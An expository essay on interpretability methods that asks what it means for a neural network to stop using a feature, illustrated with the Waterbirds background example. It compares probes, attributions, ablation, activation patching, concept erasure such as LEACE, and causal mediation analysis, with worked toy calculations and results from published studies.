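# What It Means for a Neural Network to Stop Using a Feature

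## Features, and the tools for finding out whether a network uses them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match the desired ones on many examples. Nobody specifies which properties of the examples the network should rely on, so researchers have to find out afterwards which ones it relies on. They usually say that the network "uses" some feature of its input, such as the sex of a job applicant or the background of a photograph. If they then retrain the network, they may say that it has "stopped using" that feature. The meaning of these statements depends on what the researchers mean by "use", which varies.

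In a standard test case, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) combined photographs of birds and landscapes and trained a network to sort the composites into waterbirds and landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Sagawa and colleagues' network got 97.3% of test images right on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

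Suppose someone retrains this classifier and says it has stopped using the background. They might mean that its answers no longer change when the background does, that nothing inside the network represents the background any more, or that the part of the network that used to process backgrounds now does something else. A network can fit one of these descriptions but not another.

### Activations, directions and features

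A network computes in layers. The first layer takes the image as a list of pixel values and turns it into another list of numbers. Each later layer transforms the list from the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for each class. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is called the activation at that layer, and each number in the list belongs to one neuron.

Most language models and many image models are transformers, which have a more particular arrangement. Each position in the input (a piece of a word, or a patch of an image) has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to this list instead of replacing it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at a single position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey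 of research on the internal workings of networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the input and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer have added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) What an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it, but nothing obliges a later layer to read it. So a trace of the background can travel through the whole network without affecting the answer.

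A feature, in the sense needed here, is a property of the input that a network may represent: that the background is water, say, or that the bird has a hooked bill. Networks often represent such a property as a direction. An activation of 384 numbers is a point in a space of 384 dimensions, and if photographs with water in them lie further along some line in that space than photographs without, then position along the line measures the feature. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found such a line for the image model DINOv2 by subtraction. They put 64 birds on both kinds of background, averaged the difference between the two activations, and scaled the result to length one:

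$$v = \frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}, \qquad \delta = \mathbb{E}\left(z_{\text{water}} - z_{\text{land}}\right).$$

Each bird appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its contribution largely cancels, leaving mostly the background. For a new photograph with activation $z$, the inner product $\langle z, v\rangle$ gives the strength of the feature.

Researchers disagree about whether features are the units in which networks compute. One strong view is that directions best describe every concept a network represents. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) compare neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions as units of analysis. They point out that finding a direction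 that does not line up with individual neurons requires an external tool, such as a classifier.

Despite this dispute, we can still ask whether the network uses the background in the bird photographs, because the background is a property of the photograph whatever the network's own units turn out to be. But the dispute makes it risky to conclude that the background has no effect because a particular direction has none. Barez and colleagues define a feature more narrowly, as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Under that definition, an unused feature is a contradiction in terms, so the looser sense is better for asking about disuse.

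### Four tools

An invented network, small enough to work out by hand, helps show what each tool returns. Suppose its last activation has two coordinates. The bird coordinate $b$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background coordinate $g$ is +1 for water and −1 for land. The network computes the score $s = b + 2g$ and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. For a waterbird on land, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the network wrongly predicts "landbird".

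A **probe** is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict the feature from the activations without changing the network. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new images and compares it with the 50% expected from guessing if the two backgrounds are equally common. In the invented network, a probe can read $g$ directly from the activations, so it scores 100% whatever weight the network gives to $g$, including zero.

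An **attribution** is a score for how much an input region, a component or a direction contributed to an output. Many attributions start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that quantity changes. Here the gradient along the background coordinate is 2. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's current value, which gives 2 × (−1) = −2, so the background lowered this photograph's score by 2. The same calculation on pixels produces a heat map over the photograph. Real networks are not linear, so a gradient describes only small changes around one input. Barez and colleagues also warn that attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some methods' scores barely change when the network's parameters change.

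**Ablation** replaces an activation with an uninformative value and runs the rest of the network. The replacement may be zero or the activation's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. The result is the change in a measure of the output, such as a class score or the accuracy on a test set. If land and water are equally common, the average of $g$ is 0, and ablating $g$ changes the score by 2, from −1 to 1, so the network now classifies the bird correctly.

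Ablating an activation that holds several kinds of information removes all of them. **Activation patching** instead replaces the activation with its value on another input, called the donor, so the researcher can choose what to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the original sentence locates those that deal with the language. For the waterbird on land, the natural donor is the same bird on water. The patch changes $g$ from −1 to +1 and the score from −1 to 3, a change of 4. Researchers often rescale this number so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the output matches the donor's.

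Ablation and patching gave 2 and 4 for the same feature in the same photograph. Both numbers are correct, because ablation compares the actual background with no information about the background, while patching compares it with the opposite background. The choice of method can also change the conclusion about whether the network uses the feature. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model with two or more carriers, which are components or directions whose activation varies with the feature. In some such cases, patching any one carrier flips the decision, but ablating any one carrier by editing the weights does not.

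### Present, encoded, relied on

Much of the confusion about "use" comes from conflating three claims. The background is *present* if it appears in the photograph. The network *encodes* it if a stated kind of reader, such as a linear probe, can recover it from the activations. The output *relies on* it if changing only the background would change the score. Fel and colleagues illustrate the difference between encoding and reliance with a program that screens résumés. It may represent the applicant's gender, but it should give the same score when only the gender changes. The invented network also encodes the background without relying on it if its score becomes $s = b$. The probe still recovers the background perfectly, but the other three tools all return zero.

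Trained networks can be like this too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half, and in one version both halves predicted the label perfectly during training. The resulting network went by the digit alone: in the worst group of test images where the halves disagreed, its accuracy was 0%. Yet a logistic regression on its final activations could still tell the coats from the dresses with high accuracy. The garment was encoded, and on those images the output did not rely on it. (With cars and trucks in the bottom half, which are much harder to tell apart than digits, the result did not hold up under a perfect correlation.)

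In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with birds, a network that had seen only matching backgrounds in training scored 38.4% in the worst group of ordinary composites, but 94% when the background was replaced with plain grey. With no landscape in the image, its answers mostly followed the bird. A claim about reliance therefore concerns a network together with a range of inputs, since "it ignores the bird" would have been true of some photographs and false of others.

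A network that relies on the background must encode it in some form, since the background can affect the output only through the activations. (If the network has a route around the layer under study, the encoding may be on that route instead.) But a particular probe may not detect that form. At one layer of a network from which Fel and colleagues had removed the linear traces of the background, a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98.

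### What "stopped" adds

Showing that a network has stopped using the background requires evidence that an earlier version used it and a later version does not, in the same sense of "use." Training may change the direction in which the network represents the background, and a probe fitted to the earlier version will then fail on the later one even though the information is still there.

Better accuracy does not show that a network has stopped using a feature, either. If the invented network's score changes from $b + 2g$ to $3b + 2g$, it goes from getting every mismatched photograph wrong to getting every one right. But the background still moves the score exactly as much as before, because only the weight on the bird has changed. Whether the network still "uses" the background depends partly on whether the output that matters is the score or the label. An auditor who checked only the labels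 would find no remaining effect of the background.

The claim about the later version is also negative, which makes it harder to support. One pair of photographs that differ only in the background and receive different scores is enough to show that a network relies on the background. Ruling out reliance would require knowing the scores for every such pair. The test set of Fel and colleagues contains 256 birds, each on both backgrounds, which is large for the field. Even if a network gave the same label to both versions of all 256 birds, the true rate of changed labels among similar photographs could still be a little over 1%, at 95% confidence.

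Each tool can produce false negatives. Researchers often take a poor probe score to mean that the information is absent, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes, but a different probe might have found it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats a probe's success as good evidence that information is present, but its failure as poor evidence that it is absent. Ablation can miss a component's role when there is a second route to the same output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component that responds if either of two earlier components does. Disrupting one of the two changes nothing because the other is still intact, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will find that neither seems to matter. They add that patching results hold only for the kind of inputs used in the experiment. A claim of disuse is still possible, but it has to state which inputs, readers and interventions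 it covers, and how small an effect the test could have detected.

A claim that a network uses a feature, such as the background of a photograph, also has to state what counts as use. There are four main accounts. The most permissive counts the background as used if the activations carry information about it. The second asks whether the output would have been different if the background had been. The third asks whether the background helped cause the output, which some philosophers of causation would say it can do without making a difference, as when two causes are at work and either would have been enough. The fourth looks at the job a component does in the computation. All four give the same answer for many networks and many photographs. They give different answers when a network holds several copies of a feature, when a backup component takes over after an ablation, when two features occupy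 the same part of the input, and when training moves a feature without removing it.

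## Use as information the network carries

If an activation contains no information about the background, nothing the network computes from that activation can depend on the background. This is the simplest argument that a network has stopped using a feature. An auditor can make it without understanding the later layers or knowing their weights, and the conclusion would still hold if someone replaced those layers.

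Information theory gives the argument an exact form. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between an activation $X$ and a feature $Z$ measures how much one reveals about the other to a reader with unlimited computing power. It is zero when the two are statistically independent. No calculation on $X$ can increase it, so an output $f(X)$ satisfies

$$I(f(X);Z) \le I(X;Z).$$

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, starts from this inequality. It calls "use" vague but treats mutual information between the feature and the activations as necessary for it. Concept erasure therefore edits the activations until no reader can recover the feature, so that the rest of the network cannot use it. A company could in principle erase the applicant's sex from the activations of a finished résumé screener this way, without retraining it.

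### Erasing a feature by projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method they call iterative nullspace projection. They first train a linear classifier to predict the feature. If the feature has two values, the classifier looks only at an activation's position along one direction $w$. With $w$ scaled to length one, they delete that component from every activation:

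$$x \leftarrow x - \langle w, x\rangle\, w.$$

The edited activations lie in the classifier's nullspace, where $\langle w,x\rangle = 0$, so this classifier now gives them all the same score. A newly trained classifier can often still predict the feature's value using another direction. The procedure therefore repeats the two steps until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

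One experiment tried to remove gender associations from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Before the editing, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of editing, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%.

Every round also deletes whatever else lies along the deleted direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds, and disturbs the remaining space less. A theorem in *LEACE* explains why one can be enough. A linear reader can do no better than the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. (A loss is the penalty for a wrong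 prediction. The convex ones include the loss that logistic regression minimises.)

One half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same average activation, a linear reader can do no better than giving every input the same score. This is because the reader's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average activation, and under a convex loss, spreading scores around their average can't reduce the loss. For a feature with two values, only the difference between the two averages therefore needs to be removed. The classifiers in nullspace projection generally point in a slightly different direction and leave part of that difference behind.

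LEACE removes that difference in three steps. It whitens the activations, which means re-expressing them so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated. It then finds the part of each whitened activation that lies along the directions correlated with the feature. Finally it converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

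Here $W$ whitens the activations, $P$ projects onto the correlated directions and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. Of all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that equalise the averages, this one moves the activations least in mean squared distance.

Two classes can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every land photograph, and +1 or −1, equally often, for water. Both averages are 0, so the LEACE guarantee holds, but a classifier that squares the coordinate identifies the background every time. Even a linear score with a cutoff at 0.5 classifies 75% of the photographs correctly if the backgrounds are equally common. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only convex losses, because classification accuracy is not a convex loss.

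The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' activations for photographs of faces. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing would score 0.5. On the fitting data, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the guarantee requires. On new faces, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and small nonlinear networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

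Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that a feature can be unreadable across a whole dataset but readable within a part of it, such as the nurses in a set of biographies. This matters especially for spurious features. He and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable for linear readers when the feature and the task label are correlated. In the bird photographs, the presence of a waterbird is evidence of a water background. If the activations still separate the two kinds of bird on average, the eraser can equalise the backgrounds overall only by leaving an opposite difference between backgrounds among the waterbirds, the landbirds or both. In their medical example, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the erased feature was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. A reader given the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771.

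### Absent for which reader, and at which layer

"Absent" has so far meant absent for linear readers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the reader part of the definition. Choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ be the lowest average log loss that any of them achieves when predicting the feature blind, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$ the lowest when they see the activation. The usable information is the improvement:

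$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, computation can create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. For example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but it has almost no usable information for someone who cannot decrypt it until someone else does.

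This weakens the argument from absence as people usually apply it. The inequality it relies on holds for mutual information, but a probe measures usable information. In the example with 0 and ±1, no logistic regression can find the background at first, but any can after a later layer takes the absolute value. The layers after the probed one are together nonlinear and usually more powerful than the probe.

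In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to remove a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They then trained new linear probes on the layers after it. These probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the edited layer was one of the first seven, but 17 to 46 points when it was in the second half of the network. The later layers may have rebuilt the feature from nonlinear traces, or from the special marker tokens, which they had left unedited.

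Allowing any function to serve as the reader would restore the argument, but almost no information would then count as absent. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that such a reader's success mostly reflects the input data and shows only that the network has not destroyed the information. By this standard, a network that passes on every pixel would "use" everything in the photograph.

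Erasing a feature from all readers is much harder than erasing it from linear ones. *LEACE* conjectures that it is intractable in general without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, since a network could in the worst case encrypt the feature. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called the problem largely open. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports better protection against nonlinear readers, with a tradeoff between protection and the usefulness of the activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against nonlinear readers for an encoder whose output is independent of the feature but still allows reconstruction when the feature is supplied.

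### Encoding without use

The better-known objection is that a network can encode a feature without using it. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile an extensive catalogue of what network activations contain, and many took a successful probe as a sign that the network relied on the feature it detected.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can detect a feature that is useless for a network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set, they used only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For another, they used an equally large sample with mixed tenses. In one architecture, a probe for tense, which would score 50% by guessing, scored 82.79% on the past-tense network and 82.93%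 on the mixed-tense one.

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that training started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and nearly equal. They did not test whether changing a sentence's tense would change the past-tense network's answers. The experiment therefore shows that a network can encode information that isn't useful in training, which falls slightly short of showing that the network doesn't use it.

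Elazar and colleagues removed a linguistic property from BERT's last layer by nullspace projection and checked how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any edit, it was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions instead.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (commonest-value guess) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
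|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage removing a property did. Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, but removing them did no damage. The first row is much weaker evidence than it seems, because deleting 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions at random did almost as much damage.

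The result for phrase boundaries is also limited, because it comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than the random control's.

The choice of eraser also changes the findings. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time. Nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Some of the damage from nullspace projection probably came from the loss of other information.

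Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the objection with finer interventions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count simple shapes. In its final layers, a linear probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the activations at the image patches containing the shapes. But replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different total left the answer unchanged, apparently because the network had already collected the count elsewhere.

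Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Removing 16 directions that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's own answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of its true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that ranked high on both counts flipped 13%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the directions on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the first two figures were closer, at 8.5% and 12.2%. The directions the probe weighted heavily therefore did affect the model's answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which directions mattered most. The effect of readable directions also varies between models.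 *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports category relations that are linearly readable in all four models tested, but whose directions often have little control over the output of one of them, Qwen3 14B.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that a probe can support claims about what can be decoded from a layer, but not about what would happen if the layer were changed.

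### How much absence disuse requires

The argument from absence holds in one direction, but only with a stricter notion of absence than zero mutual information. A minimal example from He and colleagues carries over to the invented bird network. Suppose the network's last activation holds only the product $bg$, which is +1 when bird and background match and −1 when they do not. If birds and backgrounds are paired at random, with both values of each equally common, $bg$ is +1 for half the photographs with water backgrounds and half of those with land backgrounds, so no reader, however powerful, can guess the background from it better than chance. Yet if the network's score is $s = bg$, changing the background reverses every answer. The output depends on the background without carrying any information about the background alone, so mutual information is not necessary for use.

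The background of a photograph cannot influence the network's output if changing only the background leaves the activations exactly the same at a layer that every path to the output crosses. The later layers then receive identical numbers and return identical scores. In a transformer, the residual stream must stay the same at every position, because attention can retrieve from one position information that an eraser has removed from another.

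A network can stop using a feature while still encoding it. An auditor who required the information to be absent would fail the invented network with $s = b$, which encodes the background but ignores it. That requirement might also be impossible to meet. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that even zero mutual information is not always feasible, and bounds how much other information erasure can preserve.

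Ravichander and colleagues suggest that failed probes can mean more than successful ones, which is reasonable if the probe is at least as capable as the layers that follow. But a linear probe's failure can mislead, as it did in Huang and Chang's counting network. In the middle layers, their probe recovered the total only poorly from the image patches containing shapes. Yet when they copied the activation at one of those patches from an image with two shapes into an image with one, the network answered "two".

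## Use as making a difference to the output

Most researchers would say that the invented network with $s = bg$ uses the background, since its answer reverses whenever the background changes. For them, a network uses a feature if changing only that feature would change the output. The network has stopped using the background once changing a photograph's background would never change its score.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to David Hume, who described a cause as something without which the effect would not have existed, and to David Lewis, who made the description precise in 1973. The philosopher James Woodward tied it to experiments. In his view, called interventionism, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring a storm, so the needle does not cause storms, however well it predicts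 them. An intervention on X must also not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. If someone swaps the background of an image and also shrinks the bird, a change in the network's score is poor evidence that the background made a difference.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question, which Joshi and colleagues apply to networks: whether A and B go together, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. Medical researchers can rarely answer the third, because a patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it. An auditor can run the same photograph through a network twice and change one number inside the network the second time, but knowing that this number represents only the background is harder. Joshi and colleagues therefore accept an ablation as evidence that editing a component changes how often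 a model refuses requests on the tested prompts, but not as evidence that the component is *the* mechanism of refusal.

### Changing the feature in the input

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the input version of the account an exact form. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if the feature had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the feature if, with probability one,

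$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For the bird classifier, an auditor can paste the same bird onto water and onto land and compare the two scores. The auditor doesn't need access to the network's internals but does need both versions of the photograph, and most datasets contain only one version of each example.

Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant predictor must meet on ordinary data, which depend on how the data arose. If the label causes the input, as a bird's species affects its photograph, the output must be independent of the feature among examples with the same label. Waterbirds on land must get the same distribution of scores as waterbirds on water. If the input causes the label, and the feature and label are related only through a common cause, the output must be independent of the feature overall. This second condition would wrongly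 reject an invariant bird classifier. Most photographs with water show waterbirds, so even a classifier that ignored the water would give those photographs higher waterbird scores on average.

A network can meet the right condition without being invariant. Suppose the score is $b + 2gh$, where $h$ is +1 for birds facing left and −1 for birds facing right, and half the birds of each kind on each background face each way. On both water and land, half the waterbirds then score 3 and half score −1. The condition holds because it constrains only groups of photographs. But invariance is defined for each photograph separately, and swapping the background changes every score by 4.

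Someone who has both versions of an input must still decide what "all else fixed" means. A real lake brings reflections and wet feathers that are missing when the lake is pasted in. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a tester changes the genre of a film review by replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Likewise, an auditor who changes only the name on a résumé leaves in place the women's football team listed further down. A screener could give both versions the same score and still rely on the applicant's sex, so an unchanged score is evidence only that the screener doesn't use the traces the auditor altered.

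### Total, direct and indirect effects

Paired inputs show whether a feature matters but not where in the network it has its influence. Pearl's mediation analysis addresses this by treating a component as a stage between input and output. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the same input with the feature changed, and $a(x)$ the component's normal activation on $x$. Write $Y(x, a)$ for the output when the network reads $x$ but a researcher sets the component to $a$. Then

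$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x', a(x')) - Y(x, a(x)),\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(x', a(x)) - Y(x, a(x)),\\
\text{indirect effect} &= Y(x, a(x')) - Y(x, a(x)).
\end{aligned}$$

The paired-input test measures the total effect. Activation patching measures the indirect effect, and the direct effect is the part that bypasses the component. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied these quantities to grammar, using ratios instead of differences. In the language model GPT-2, when the verb came straight after its subject, switching the subject between singular and plural multiplied the odds of the originally wrong verb form by roughly 1,000 to 5,000, depending on the size of the model.

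The direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Suppose the output is the product of two copies of a feature, each 0 when the feature is absent and 1 when it is present, and only one copy passes through the component. Adding the feature to the input changes the output from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. But changing only one copy from 0 to 1 leaves the product at 0, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. An auditor who measured only the indirect effect would wrongly conclude that the component plays no part in producing the output.

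Researchers also use these terms for a change made to the component itself. The total effect of patching an attention head then includes every response in later layers (it equals the indirect effect defined above), while the head's direct effect is only what the head itself adds to the final scores. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, show how much the two can differ. In the language model Gemma 2B, patching one head in layer 13 changed the choice between singular and plural verbs more than patching any other head at that position. Yet most of the direct contribution came from MLPs, above all from a single neuron in the same layer. The head writes the subject's number along one direction, and the neuron responds to it by promoting plural or singular verbs, so the head's direct effect alone understates its importance.

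### A patch worked through

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model Pythia-1b continues phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". It measures the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the right verb ("is") and that of the wrong one ("are"). The average over 192 pairs of sentences was 3.48, which corresponds to the right verb being about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. For the partner sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet", the same measure was −3.48, because the ratio keeps the verbs in the same order although "are" is now the right one.

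The patch takes three runs:

1. Run "The keys to the cabinet" and save the output of head 7 in layer 13 at the last word.
2. Run "The key to the cabinet" normally and record the measure.
3. Run "The key to the cabinet" again, with the saved output in place of the head's own.

On average the measure fell from 3.48 to −1.25. The network now preferred "are" by a factor of about 3.5, although the sentence it was reading had a singular subject. Replacing the subject itself would have lowered the measure by 6.96, so the head accounts for

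$$\frac{3.48 - (-1.25)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 68\%$$

of the full change. When Yao and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average instead, the measure fell to 1.15, a loss of 67%. A weaker channel through a head in layer 15 carries some of what remains.

The experiment also supports a claim of disuse. Yao and colleagues found one direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that had about as much effect as the whole head. Averaging away the other 255 dimensions left the measure at 3.64, slightly above where it started. The network therefore hardly relies on those dimensions for the number of the verb in these sentences, though they may matter for something else.

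### Breaking the behaviour and restoring it

Yao and colleagues call their 67% a measure of necessity and their 68% a measure of sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish the two by the direction of the patch. They call an input clean if it produces the behaviour of interest, and corrupted if it has been changed so that it does not. Noising tests necessity by copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests sufficiency by copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns.

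The two tests can give different results for the same component, depending on how later layers combine it with other components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first two cases in this table, and the third extends them.

| The behaviour needs | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | breaks it | changes nothing |
| either A or B | changes nothing | restores it |
| any two of A, B and C | changes nothing | changes nothing |

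When either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, the behaviour is overdetermined. Mueller warns that researchers who test for counterfactual dependence will systematically miss such causes. Denoising detects them. But if any two of three components are enough, both tests give zero for every component, even though corrupting any two together would destroy the behaviour. So zeros for individual components are not evidence that the network could do without all of them, and an auditor also has to patch components in groups.

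Denoising can also make an early component look unused. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination. When the input is replaced with two unrelated words, restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". Restoring only the head is not, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising the head would show that it is necessary.

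### What to put in the activation's place

An ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice can decide the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and its variation around that average:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of every photograph. Its output does not vary with the background, but zeroing it could change every answer, so a zero ablation would wrongly suggest that the head matters for backgrounds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists, among other alternatives, using whichever constant harms the model least.

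Replacing a coordinate with its average can also hide the fact that the network uses it. Suppose a later neuron responds only when the background coordinate $g$ is above 0.5. For a photograph with land in the background, $g$ is −1 and the average is 0, neither of which activates the neuron. Replacing $g$ with its average therefore changes nothing, whereas patching in +1 from a photograph with water does. Researchers call a value copied from another input a resampled value. The network does produce such values, but the result depends on which input is chosen.

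The choice of replacement values affects the results. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits, which are small sets of connections meant to perform a task alone, by ablating everything outside them. When the replacement values were averages, the circuits for completing a computer program's documentation scored 0.00 in two language models, but a circuit for the same task in a third scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared how well circuits did on the group of inputs they came from and on other groups. With resampled values, they did slightly but significantly better on their own group in every model. With averages, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zeros it disappeared.

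Zeroing a head is a fair test of whether someone could delete it. To test whether the output would change if the background changed, one has to patch in the head's activations from an input with the other background.

Some researchers corrupt the input with random noise instead of choosing a second input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, where it was two to five times as large as when they swapped the subject, such as a landmark, for another. Swapping produced no salient peak. In a smaller model, noise made a head that helps with a task by detecting a repeated name appear to harm it, and the head's usual pattern of attention largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the network's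 normal workings, and they recommend swapping words.

### Activations the network never produces

Swapping words keeps the inputs natural, but a patch can still produce an unnatural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$, with coordinates measured from its centre. Patching the first coordinate of an activation at $(r, 0)$ into one at $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. This departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also trigger computations that never happen on real inputs.

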